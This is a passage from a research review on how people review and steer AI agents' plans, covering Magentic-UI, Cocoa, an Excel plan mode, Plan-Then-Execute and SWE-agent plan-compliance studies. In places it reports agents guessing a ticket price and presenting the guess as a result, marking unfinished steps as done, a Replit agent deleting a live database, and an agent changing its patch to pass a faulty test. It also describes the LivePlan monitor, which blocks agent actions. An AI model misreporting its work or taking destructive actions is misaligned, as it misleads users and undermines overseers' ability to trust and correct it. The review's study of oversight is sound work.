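Twelve people then used Magentic-UI for an hour each. They ran three tasks at the same time: adding a Hawaiian pizza to an online order, collecting a recipe site's tuna appetizers in a CSV file, and calculating what a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) appears to report more about the same sessions, since the tasks and many of the quotations match.

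Participants liked the plans. Seven edited a plan before starting, usually to add a preference. Four said the system followed plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it hadn't adopted their changes, and one of them complained that "it seemed like it had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Three participants, possibly including some of the same people, thought it excessive to have to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves.

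The results were worse than this reception suggests. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted wrong results in one of nine pizza attempts, five of ten recipe attempts and ten of twelve aquarium attempts. The most common problem in the aquarium task was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened to six people. Three of them noticed, but none of those three reached the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which showed three items in the cart, although the browser showed two.

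The participants could hardly have caught the estimated price by reviewing the plan, because a step such as "find the ticket prices" reads the same whether the agent later finds the price or makes one up. They could have checked the browser, but they had three tasks to watch, and several found the long record of actions tiring to go through.

The researchers next tried three ways of summarising a finished run. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the process looked reasonable. One believed the result because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A sensible plan can therefore make people less likely to notice an error, because it gives them a reason to stop checking.

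In a final experiment, 12 new people each judged whether eight answers from finished runs were correct, four in Magentic-UI's usual display and four in a new one. The new display listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, with links to the evidence. Accuracy barely changed, with 35 of 48 answers judged correctly in the usual display and 37 of 48 in the new one. People took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 with the usual one. When they mistakenly accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the usual one.

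With so few participants, the gain in speed could be due to chance, and the size of the increase in confidence is very uncertain. But the way the researchers marked the requirements could plausibly explain the extra confidence. They did it by hand, following the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick, much as a coding agent's task list can show an unfinished step as done.

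### Why live websites upset a plan

The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and visitors had to tick a box to get the price for Washington residents. Someone planning the task without opening the ticket page would probably not know about these choices. The Orchestrator can search the web while it plans, but a search may not show what appears after the agent fills in a form or logs in.

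A coding agent can usually read the files it means to change, and they stay the same until somebody with access edits them. But a website's owner can change a price, sell the last seat or add a CAPTCHA after the user has approved the plan. A web agent also has less freedom to try something and start again, because it may not get a refund if it buys the wrong tickets, whereas a developer can restore an earlier version of the code.

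Limits are harder to enforce on a website, too. A rule based on file paths can protect the `billing` folder from edits, but a click specifies only a button or a place on the page, and its effect depends on how the website responds. To enforce "don't subscribe to anything", the harness would have to identify which buttons start a subscription. This is why Magentic-UI can allow every scroll but has to use a model to check many clicks.

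The case for changing a plan along the way is stronger for web tasks than for coding tasks, because a web agent discovers the conditions of most steps only when it reaches them. But the difference is one of degree. The agent at Replit was working on code and still deleted a live database, and a coding agent that deploys to an outside service can meet the same surprises as a web agent booking a hotel.

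### Planning again after each step

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) built Cocoa, a research assistant that lets the person and the agent alternate between planning and doing. They first interviewed nine doctoral students, who kept questions, notes and to-do items together in project documents. The students wanted help with finding literature but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. Cocoa therefore puts the plan inside a document and lets the researcher assign each step to the agent or to themselves.

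In the paper's example, a researcher highlights a question about how AI agents could ask people for feedback. Cocoa proposes several plans, and she picks one. She has the agent list relevant topics, assigns herself the step of supplying a few papers she already knows, and leaves the wider search to the agent. She can run the whole plan at once or one step at a time. Either way, Cocoa stops when it reaches her step.

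Each step's result opens in a side panel. She can delete irrelevant papers and add missing ones before the next step uses the list. If the results give her a new idea, she can reword the next step or take it over herself. When an edit makes the later steps incoherent, Cocoa replaces them with new suggestions. The design borrows from computational notebooks, in which data scientists run a program in small pieces and inspect each result before continuing.

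Cocoa's software fixes the order of the steps, since it doesn't let users run them out of sequence, and it stops at each step assigned to the person. A model still decides how to carry out each step assigned to the agent. A person can approve a plan after a glance, but at these stops they have to do part of the work.

Feng and colleagues tested Cocoa with 16 researchers in or near computer science between October and December 2024. Each participant brought two tasks from their own projects and did one with Cocoa and the other with a chat assistant beside an ordinary document editor. Both systems used the same GPT-4o agent and the same tools for searching papers. Participants spent about 25 minutes with each system, and Feng's team coded videos of the sessions to see how they used that time.

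| Activity | Chat | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|
| Reading what the agent produced | 54.1% | 33.6% |
| Planning, or prompting the agent for something new | 17.4% | 21.5% |
| Carrying out steps or changing the agent's results | 3.1% | 15.2% |

People spent less of their time only reading and more of it working on the results. The small difference in planning could be due to chance. The activities don't match exactly between the two conditions, because the chat had no steps for the person to carry out.

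Participants completed 86 plan steps with Cocoa. They edited the wording of 28 (32.6%) and reassigned 15. They also added 12 steps and deleted four. These counts don't show whether participants left a step alone because it was good or because changing it wasn't worth the trouble.

Participants rated Cocoa higher than the chat on whether they could easily steer it towards something helpful, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3, and none rated it lower. The median for ease of use was 4 for Cocoa and 4.5 for the chat. That difference wasn't statistically significant, though a study of 16 people could miss a modest drop in ease of use. Ratings of usefulness didn't differ significantly either. Nobody graded the research from the sessions, so the study doesn't establish that people who steered more got better results.

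The comparison also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from changing the plan between steps. The chat had no editable plan, so the improvement might have come from just having one. Feng and colleagues suggest testing a version of Cocoa without step-by-step execution, which would help separate the two effects.

In the lab, most participants gave every step to the agent, some out of curiosity and others because time was short. Seven of the 16 then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, including close reading, running experiments and deciding on strategy. One often kept the last step because it concerned the project's main new idea, and they did not trust the agent with something nobody had done before. These seven had chosen to continue, so they may have been unusually keen on this way of working, and they had no other system to compare it with.

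The agent used in 2024 couldn't run code or interpret figures, and current agents are much better at finding and summarising papers. So the share of steps that people corrected then is a poor guide to how many they would correct today. But some of their reasons for keeping a step for themselves don't depend on the agent's ability. Several of the students interviewed at the start valued the thinking for its own sake, or worried about losing ownership of the work.

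### Agreeing once or revising along the way

Suppose the search for "computer-use" papers also returns studies of children's screen time. If the user has agreed to the two-step plan and gone to do something else, Coder may put those studies in the file too. With Cocoa's step-by-step setting, the user would see the list first and could delete the irrelevant papers and narrow the search. Magentic-UI also lets the user pause and change the remaining steps, but only someone watching at the right moment will think to do so. In the aquarium task, one of the two people who noticed the assumption about residency happened to be looking at the screen.

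If the agent stops after each step, the person has to be there to continue. Many of Magentic-UI's users wanted to leave it running, and one said watching it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". Two of Cocoa's users liked running all the steps at once for a similar reason, knowing they could go back and correct one later. Correcting steps afterward is reasonable for a literature search, where a mistake wastes some time and computing, but not for a purchase.

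Assigning one step to the user is a compromise, if the user can tell where there will be something to decide. For the aquarium, the agent could report the ticket types, the user could choose the day and residency, and the agent could do the arithmetic. The user would only need to know in advance that ticket pages tend to contain choices, not that this one has a residency box.

When a plan changes after every step, the person also knows less about what is coming. Someone who approves the first step of a travel booking may want to know that the fourth won't spend more than $500. Like the line about `billing`, that limit should hold through every version of the plan. Neither Magentic-UI's action guard nor Cocoa's step assignments turn a limit written in the plan into a rule, though the guard should still ask for approval before a purchase.

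In May 2026 Microsoft released MagenticLite, the successor to Magentic-UI. Its software now "plans incrementally" so that small models can recover from mistakes during long tasks. Microsoft Research's announcement, *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5*, says that users can still see a record of the agent's actions and take over, and that the agent still stops for approval at critical points. The announcement doesn't mention an editable plan, but Microsoft's *Magentic-UI* project page still listed joint planning in June, so Microsoft may not have dropped it.

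An agent that plans incrementally can adapt to a changed website, but incremental planning alone doesn't give the user the kind of control Cocoa does. If the agent chooses each step and carries on, the user can object only by interrupting or when the agent reaches a critical point.

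## Two experiments on people who review an agent's plan

The comparison of Cocoa with a chat assistant couldn't isolate the effect of an editable plan, but two other experiments come closer. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compared a spreadsheet agent that had an added plan mode with the same agent starting work at once. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave people plans whose faults the researchers already knew, and separately varied whether people could change the plan and whether they could step in while the agent carried it out.

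### Planning first in Excel

Kumar's team works at Microsoft, which has since released a plan mode in Excel's built-in agent. In the prototype they tested, a person might ask for a household budget. The agent reads the workbook and asks questions, such as what period the budget should cover and where the income comes from. It then writes a plan of at most seven steps, each one sentence long and without technical detail. If the person skips a question, the agent makes an assumption instead of asking again, and shows that assumption in the plan. The person can add, delete, move or reword steps in a pane above the chat, and can run the whole plan or only the steps up to a chosen point.

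In early trials, a single agent had instructions for both planning and acting, and it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while planning or edit the plan while acting. Kumar and colleagues therefore split it into two agents. The planning agent has a tool for displaying the plan but none for changing the spreadsheet. The acting agent can change the spreadsheet, read the plan and update the status of each step, but it can't rewrite the plan.

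OpenDev also leaves planning to a separate agent, but the two Excel agents share the whole conversation, so less of what the planner learned gets lost. The split also controls when work starts, because the planning agent can't edit anything. After that, the plan is mostly a guide for the acting agent, which decides what each step requires and reports its own progress. A step marked "Done" is therefore no better evidence that the work was finished than a tick on a coding agent's task list. But the agent can't alter the approved plan to match what it did.

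In February 2026, 24 people tried both modes, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used spreadsheets regularly and knew formulas, but almost none had used an agent in a spreadsheet before. Each person did two tasks, one in each mode, with about 15 minutes for each. One group made a personal budget and schedule, and the other chose a holiday and a film from large tables of data. The tasks had no single right answer, and only the person knew much of the information the agent needed.

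The researchers counted every requirement people stated, such as an expense category or a hotel price limit, and recorded what prompted it. The table gives the average number per person.

| What prompted the requirement | Plan mode | Starting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the person volunteered it) | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| A question from the agent | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Reading the plan | 0.7 | No plan to read |
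| Seeing the agent's edits | 1.3 | 3.1 |

In plan mode, the agent asked 99 questions and people answered 88 of them. People stated only 14% of their requirements after the agent had begun editing, compared with 41% when it started editing immediately. They stated about 6.5 distinct requirements in either mode, so planning didn't give them many more ideas. In plan mode, they stated their requirements earlier and in more detail, mostly in their answers to the agent's questions.

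The plan itself prompted few requirements. Ten of the 24 participants (42%) changed the first plan they saw, which is close to the 39% of plans that Claude Code's users reject, although that 39% counts plans, not people. Only two participants edited the plan directly, and six ran part of it before the rest, but 14 praised being able to edit or rearrange the steps. Kumar and colleagues conclude that such controls are valuable even when people don't use them, because having them makes people feel in control. The controls may have that effect, but feeling in control doesn't help anyone find the step that needs correcting.

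People sometimes change an editable plan. Cocoa's users reworded about a third of the steps in theirs, but they were planning research on their own projects and may have cared more about the details than someone testing a budget for 15 minutes.

### Similar workbooks, happier users

Plan mode took slightly longer overall, at 10.4 minutes on average compared with 8.8 without it. People sent fewer messages to refine the finished work, but this didn't make up for the time spent on questions and the plan. The agent generated less text in plan mode, about 11,000 tokens compared with 17,000, perhaps partly because it built less. For the budget, the median workbook had 4.5 tables in plan mode and 10.5 without it.

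Many of the extra tables added little, and the workbooks had similar contents. The median budget contained 9 features in plan mode and 10.5 without it. In the holiday and film tasks, people filtered or sorted by a median of 4.5 and 5 columns of data. Nearly everyone was satisfied with the result in both modes. The researchers counted what the workbooks contained but didn't grade their formulas, so the study doesn't show whether planning prevented mistakes.

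Even so, people preferred plan mode on almost every question about creativity and collaboration. Those who made a budget and a schedule preferred it more strongly than those who searched the data for a film and a holiday. The nine people who gave the most requirements at the start enjoyed the other mode more. When the tool asked one participant to plan that much, they felt that "I might as well just do that myself".

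Some of the preference could come from how the researchers introduced the two modes. They demonstrated plan mode's controls but only briefly explained the other mode, which was a familiar chat. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected people's opinions. Their script also had the researcher answer the agent's questions in a sample task, which may have encouraged participants to do the same. The demonstration is less likely to explain why so few people edited the plan, because the researcher had told them they could.

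### Six errands and three faulty plans

He and colleagues tested 248 people recruited online. Their agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model far weaker than current ones, so its failure rate is a poor guide to today's agents. The results on how people judged its plans are probably a better guide, though a stronger model may produce faults that are harder to see.

Each person did six everyday tasks in a simulation, so nobody's money was at risk. The researchers chose three tasks where the agent had written a correct plan and three where its plan was faulty. They divided people into four groups. One group could change nothing, one could change the plan, one could change the agent's actions, and one could change both.

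People who could change the plan were able to edit, add, delete and split steps before the agent began. Those who could change the actions saw each one before it ran, and could accept it, comment on it or specify another. They could also ask the agent to try again if they didn't like the result.

The software turned each main step of a plan into exactly one action, which caused the fault in the currency task. A customer wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, but the plan put both transactions under step 2, so the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. To fix this, the person had to split the step. In the repair task, the last step was to notify the user, but the agent had no tool for this. In the published run, it requested the same television repair twice.

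To measure trust, He and colleagues asked people whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution to do so. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5. They called a person's trust in a plan "calibrated" if the person trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a plan rated lower. To measure accuracy, they compared the agent's actions with a correct sequence, allowing harmless extras such as another search for flights.

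The table shows what share of the 127 people who couldn't edit the original plan trusted it, and what share of results were correct in each of the four groups.

| Task | Fault in the original plan | Trusted it | Correct: could change nothing | Correct: plan only | Correct: actions only | Correct: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Two transactions in one step | 84% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
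| Credit card payment | No step to look up the full card number | 84% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair | A step that no tool could carry out | 94% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarm | None | 95% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | None | 86% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | None | 81% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

Across all six tasks, the groups got 47% to 56% right, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Letting people make changes improved results in some tasks and worsened them in others.

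### How people made good plans worse

The harm was clearest in the alarm task. The user wanted an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning except Thursday, when it should ring at 8:00 in the evening. The agent's plan was correct, but people who could edit it lowered its average rating from 5 to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other, and they got fewer correct results.

He and colleagues don't report which edits did the damage, but the layout of the plans suggests how it could happen. Each main step had smaller lines under it, and some of these contained details the agent needed. One line in the alarm plan gave the new time and the day. Someone who deleted it to tidy the plan would leave the step "Set the new alarm time" without a time.

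People used the delete button 394 times, the button for adding a step 183 times, and the button for splitting 126 times. Some complained that the plans were too detailed, and some asked for an undo button, which the tool lacked. The researchers paid a small bonus for every high-quality plan, which may have encouraged people to look for something to improve.

The rating scale also explains part of the result. Half of the plans started at 5, the top score, so editing could only leave their ratings unchanged or lower them. The study therefore can't show how editing affects plans in general, because that depends on how many need it. It does show that reviewers can introduce mistakes as well as remove them. With a better agent, more plans will be right before anyone edits them, so careless edits will make up a larger share of the risk.

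### Why people trusted the faulty plans

Among people who couldn't edit the plans, about 87% trusted the faulty ones and about 87% trusted the correct ones, which gives no sign that they could tell the two apart. He and colleagues think people trusted the faulty plans because they looked plausible. The plans had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote that they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

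The currency plan looked fine as directions, since it mentioned both transactions and a bank clerk could have followed it. It failed because the software ran it as a program with one action per step, much like the "dumb executive" that Agre and Chapman describe. The tutorial had explained this rule, but most of the people who could have split the step didn't. A person reviewing a plan that software will execute literally has to know what the software will do with the words as well as what they mean.

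Trusting a faulty plan was sometimes more reasonable than the scoring suggests. The credit card plan lacked a step, but the agent still got the right result in 78% of runs without intervention. The researchers counted trust in that plan as miscalibrated, even though someone who expected it to work would usually have been right. The currency task is better evidence of miscalibrated trust, because 84% of participants trusted a plan that never succeeded unless somebody changed it.

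The three faulty plans were also for the three tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskiest, two involving money and one a repair. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of risk and of the faults. People trusted plans less when they thought a task was risky, but most still trusted the three faulty ones. They might have read the plans more carefully if their own money had been at stake.

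### The one task where stepping in clearly helped

For the trip to Japan, the agent had a correct plan, which told it to prepare several itineraries, select one and book hotels. But when nobody intervened, it usually selected an itinerary that didn't match the request, and only 6% of runs produced correct results. Among people who could change the agent's actions, 22–23% of runs did. This was the only task in which intervening during execution made a clear difference to the results.

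People could not have found the mistake by reading the plan, because the agent had not yet produced the itineraries. Of the people who had the chance to compare the itineraries with the request afterward, more than three-quarters still ended up with a wrong result.

A person who reviews a plan has therefore not checked the result. Across the experiment, the agent received a top-rated plan 717 times and still got 235 of those tasks wrong. Most of these failures occurred because the agent got details of an action wrong or didn't produce a valid action. A current model would make far fewer such errors, but a person approving its plan would still be judging only what it intends to do.

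### What a question does that a plan doesn't

In the Excel study, the agent's questions prompted almost six times as many requirements as the plan did. If planning helped people there, much of the benefit may have come from the questions. The study can't separate the two effects because plan mode always included both the questions and the plan. Testing a version that asked questions and then started work without showing a plan would separate them.

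Questions will probably work better because they direct the developer to the fact that would prevent the mistake. In the rate-limiting job, an agent could ask, "How many copies of the service are running?" The developer knows the answer and only has to type "four". If the agent instead writes "count each key's requests in the server's memory", the developer has to notice that the line doesn't account for the number of copies.

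Developers have found their own ways to get the same effect. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers at work and read more than a hundred long Reddit discussions. Some posters had the agent interview them about a feature until it had no more questions. One developer whose writing Ververs and colleagues studied talks through a design with a model before letting it write any code. He says this helps him see mistakes, even if he doesn't need or trust the answers.

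A question helps only if the agent thinks to ask it and the person knows the answer. An agent that never considers how the service runs won't ask about copies. In Magentic-UI's aquarium task, nobody could have told the agent the youth price in advance. The Excel tasks were unusually well suited to questions because they involved the person's own money, time and tastes, yet the final workbooks were still much the same. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the agent may have asked about things people would have mentioned later anyway, or that it would have included without being told.

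The benefit can be measured more reliably in programming, because tests can score the result. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses 700 underspecified programming tasks to identify which kinds of missing information matter most to an agent's success. It also examines what makes a question answerable, with a simulated user giving the answers. Real developers may be less patient or less sure of what they want than the simulated user.

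Designers can also ask the person reviewing the plan questions about it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people do writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Some had to answer short questions about the plan before judging the draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, without increasing mental load. But people thought they got more help from questions about how the outcome would change if a step were different. Their opinions didn't match what worked best, which is also a reason for caution about the preference for plan mode in Excel.

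### Checking the finished work is hard too

If approving a plan isn't enough, the person has to check the agent's work, which is also difficult. In the task about a trip to Japan, at most 42% of any group correctly judged whether the agent had succeeded.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed a visible check, and sometimes it contained a defect that passed every check. People readily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects and were still highly confident, because they ran general checks that couldn't reveal the problem or misread the evidence when they had it.

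A faulty plan is like a silent defect in that no test fails when the plan appears. But while reviewing the rate-limiting plan, the developer could ask for a test that runs all four copies of the service. Deciding then what would prove the work correct may be more useful than looking for faults in the steps.

### Would professionals do better?

Professional programmers have advantages over the people in these experiments because they can understand a technical plan, often know the code, and will have to work with the result. Their tasks also last longer. Spending an extra minute and a half on a ten-minute spreadsheet task isn't worthwhile if the result is no better, but it is if it prevents a day of work on the wrong design. When a mistake can delete data or take a service offline, even a small chance of catching it could justify a careful review.

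Some evidence supports this. People in the Excel study liked plan mode more for the two tasks that took longer. Several of the developers whose posts Park and colleagues read said that a thorough plan let them leave an agent running for days or make fewer corrections. These developers were enthusiasts, and nobody checked their results. One developer the researchers interviewed was more cautious, saying that a plan "cannot capture all of my intent" and that some gaps become visible only in the finished work.

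However, experienced developers aren't necessarily careful at every stage. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without looking closely. The survey asked about habits and didn't cover plans.

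A developer who intends to read every line of the code may reasonably skim the plan. Skimming is riskier for the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, some of whom used the plan in place of reading much of the code. They also rarely watched the agent work. If such a developer misses a fault in the plan, only the tests can still catch it.

Neither experiment tested professionals on a long job with real consequences, so their results shouldn't be applied directly to that kind of work. A better test would give developers work from their own projects, vary the questions and the plan separately, and have other people grade the code. It would also need some plans with known faults, because otherwise a developer who approves everything would look as careful as one who reads every step.

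## Whether a coding agent follows the plan in its instructions: 21,120 runs

Reviewing a plan is useful only if the agent then follows it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do so in *From Plan to Action*, using 21,120 runs of SWE-agent. This open-source harness gives a language model a code repository and a description of a problem, then lets it read files, edit them and run commands until it submits a fix.

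SWE-agent's standing instructions contain a four-phase plan for fixing a bug: find the relevant code (navigation), write a test that makes the bug appear (reproduction), change the code (patch), and test the change (validation). Programmers have worked this way for years, and several other coding agents come with much the same plan. The unmodified harness lets the model skip phases, so the plan guides the agent but doesn't bind it.

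Most of the problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from public Python projects. The researchers left out three that no model had solved. They repeated most of the experiments on Python problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark designed to keep its answers out of models' training data. They tested GPT-5 mini, Mistral's Devstral-small, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, each with eight versions of the instructions.

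| Setting | What the instructions asked for |
|---|---|
| Standard | Navigation, reproduction, patch, validation |
| No plan | Only that the changes satisfy the issue description |
| No reproduction | Navigation, patch, validation |
| No validation | Navigation, reproduction, patch |
| Regression tests | The standard plan, plus the project's existing tests at the start and the end |
| Summary | The standard plan, plus a summary of the changes before submitting |
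| Reordered | Navigation, patch, reproduction, validation |
| Reminded | The standard plan, repeated every five steps |

### Scoring a run against the plan

The researchers' software first sorted the agent's actions into phases. It builds on Graphectory, a method from *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) for turning a run into a graph. Each distinct action becomes a point in the graph, and arrows show the order of the actions. A companion format reduces the run to a sequence of phases, so reading three files, editing one and testing the edit becomes navigation, patch, validation.

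To check the sorting, the researchers sampled 20 standard-plan runs from each model and took the first action in each of the four phases, 320 actions in all. Two of them labelled these actions without seeing the software's labels. Agreement between the two people and the software was 0.99 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The check covered only the first action in each phase, and later actions, such as the twentieth in a cycle of editing and testing, may be harder to classify than an agent's first edit.

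Three scores then compare the sequence with the plan, and their geometric mean gives an overall score:

```
phase compliance = plan phases found in the run / phases in the plan
order compliance = most plan phases found in the planned order / phases in the plan
phase fidelity   = phases in the run that belong to the plan / all phases in the run

plan compliance  = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)
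```

Suppose an agent carries out all four phases but tries to reproduce the bug before it looks for the code. Its phase compliance is 4/4, or 1. At most three phases are in the planned order (navigation, patch and validation), so its order compliance is 3/4, or 0.75. It did nothing outside the plan, so its fidelity is 1. The cube root of the product of these three scores, 1 × 0.75 × 1, is about 0.91.

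An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits straight away gets 2/4 for phases, 2/4 for order and 2/2 for fidelity. The geometric mean of these scores is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or about 0.63.

Skipping a phase lowers two of the three scores, while swapping two neighbouring phases lowers only one. Under these formulas, an agent that skips validation but otherwise follows the plan gets 0.83. An agent that completes all four phases and also runs the project's existing tests gets 0.93, even though its only departure was an extra check. The score measures closeness to the plan, so it can fall even when a departure is an improvement.

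### Which phases the models skipped

Devstral-small usually carried out the standard plan's phases in the right order, but added others, mostly by running existing tests. GPT-5 mini also ran existing tests, and usually skipped the reproduction phase. It skipped this phase most often on easy problems, where the issue description often contains enough information to find the bug, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones.

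DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan, with a fidelity of 0.99, but it often omitted phases or took them in the wrong order. DeepSeek-R1 complied least. Both models often tried to reproduce the bug before looking for the code, as in the first worked example.

With Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, runs that fixed the bug followed the plan more closely than runs that failed. For DeepSeek-V3, the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5 mini's failed runs followed the plan slightly more closely than its successful ones. That could also be due to chance, or the model may have followed the plan more closely on problems it was likely to fail anyway.

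These comparisons can't show that compliance causes success. Task difficulty affects both, and a run that breaks down early never reaches the later phases. In the setting with reminders, DeepSeek-R1's failed runs contained only 28% of the plan's phases on average, or about one of the four. Many of those runs had probably gone wrong before validation was due.

On SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average. The two DeepSeek models often alternated between navigation and patching without ever validating a patch. The comparison uses 31 problems, because the researchers kept only those that at least one model had solved under the standard plan.

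### Taking the plan away

Without the plan, all four models fixed fewer bugs. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, and their runs changed little. Most of Devstral-small's runs still went through navigation, reproduction, patch and validation in that order without being told to. The DeepSeek models mostly found some code, patched it and stopped. Both fixed substantially fewer bugs, and DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop.

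Compliance is a poor measure of how much a plan influences a model. Devstral-small followed the plan best but barely needed it, so its high score mostly reflects what it would have done anyway. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least, often leaving out steps, but depended on it heavily. The researchers think the plan still kept its reasoning directed at the goal, since both DeepSeek models' runs became shorter and ended too soon without it.

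DeepSeek-R1 is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because almost any change to its instructions could disrupt it. When the researchers took reproduction out of the plan, it produced malformed tool calls on 349 problems, writing the call as ordinary text that the harness couldn't run. Asking for a summary at the end, which shouldn't affect the repair, led to the same failure on 413. Some of its loss without a plan may have had a similar cause. DeepSeek-V3 is more reliable evidence, because it also complied poorly and lost a good deal without the plan, but the researchers report no such breakdowns for it.

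Without the plan, GPT-5 mini fixed 34 bugs that it did not fix with the plan, Devstral-small fixed 28, DeepSeek-V3 fixed 23 and DeepSeek-R1 fixed 11. Much of this was luck, since the same model often succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next. When the researchers repeated the standard setting three times and counted only problems on which a model's result never varied, the counts fell to 4, 16, 4 and 7, respectively.

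In the cases they read, the plan had done harm. The agent followed its instruction to reproduce the bug first, wrote a faulty test, and then kept changing the patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Something similar could happen in the developer's rate-limiting job if the agent wrote a wrong test for line 4 of the plan and then changed the code to pass it.

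### Leaving out, moving or adding a phase

An incomplete plan did more damage than no plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with one that left out only the reproduction step. They seem to have treated the omission as a sign to skip the step, and their success rates fell notably. Removing validation from the plan hurt GPT-5 mini badly because it relied on testing to find and correct bad patches. DeepSeek-V3, which tended to skip validation anyway, lost little.

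A developer who deletes "write tests" from a plan, assuming the agent will write them anyway, may end up with fewer tests than if they had never asked for a plan.

Devstral-small was less compliant when the plan changed the order of the phases. The reordered plan put the patch before the reproduction test, but the agent still reproduced the bug first. In successful runs it had a phase compliance of 0.99 and an order compliance of 0.75, which is what an agent gets for doing all four phases with one neighbouring pair swapped. It fixed somewhat fewer bugs than under the standard plan, so the new wording had some effect even though the agent kept the old order.

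DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigation to patching, as the reordered plan specified, and fixed 196 bugs instead of 191. That gain was noise, since its success rate on problems where its results were stable went from 38.3% to 38.0%.

Adding extra phases to the plan helped little. DeepSeek-V3 did worse when it had to run the project's existing tests at the start, perhaps because pages of test output distracted it from the bug and toward the test setup. Adding a summary at the end made almost no difference for any model except DeepSeek-R1. An early phase adds text to the prompt that the model has to read past for the rest of the job, while a late one doesn't affect the work before it.

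### Reminders

Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and raised success rates, and the improvement held on the problems with stable results. The models still differed widely. The table shows averages from the runs with reminders.

| Model | Phase compliance, bug fixed | Phase compliance, not fixed | Plan compliance, bug fixed | Plan compliance, not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
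| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

GPT-5 mini still left out more than a quarter of the phases on average, even though the plan was never more than a few steps back in its prompt. Distance from the plan is therefore very unlikely to explain the omissions.

Fixed intervals are also a crude way to time reminders. Bui argues that repeating all the standing instructions in the prompt every few turns wastes tokens on rules the agent doesn't need at that moment. OpenDev instead reminds the agent when certain events occur, such as when it declares the job finished with items still open on its task list. *OPRD* (2026) tries to remove the need for reminders after training. During training, a teacher model is given reminders written from the mistakes in failed runs, and a student model is trained to match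 the teacher's behavior without them.

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group that did the 21,120 runs, compares several kinds of intervention. It adds a monitor called LivePlan to SWE-agent. LivePlan uses fixed rules to detect when the agent is about to patch before finding the bug, finish without a patch, or submit without validating. The harness then blocks the action and gives the agent advice, usually from a stronger model. After blocking a set number of actions in a row, it lets the next one through so that the run can't stall. LivePlan also detects loops, and comments on long stretches in one phase without blocking them.

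The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Pro problems fixed.

| Model doing the work | SWE-agent alone | New plan from a stronger model | Fixed messages on detecting a problem | Stronger model's advice every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8 | 18.8 | 25.0 | 28.8 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 26.1 | 28.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5 | 50.4 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 58.0 |

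Most of LivePlan's gain seems to come from the stronger model's advice about the bug. The fixed messages are the closest test of plan enforcement by itself, because they contain no outside help with the problem. They added 1.7 to 5.8 percentage points. Loops and long delays also trigger these messages, so only part of that gain comes from holding the agent to its phases.

Well-timed advice worked better than advice given on a schedule. In one run, the agent had just opened the faulty code at step 10 when it received scheduled advice to keep exploring. The review at step 15 suggested a patch, but by then the agent had decided to give up.

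An agent can do worse when it follows a bad plan, as the column for new plans shows. A stronger model read an earlier run and wrote a new plan, and two of the three models then fixed fewer bugs than with SWE-agent's generic plan. In one case, the new plan was to work in a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps trying to find the file and ended without a patch, on a problem it had solved before.

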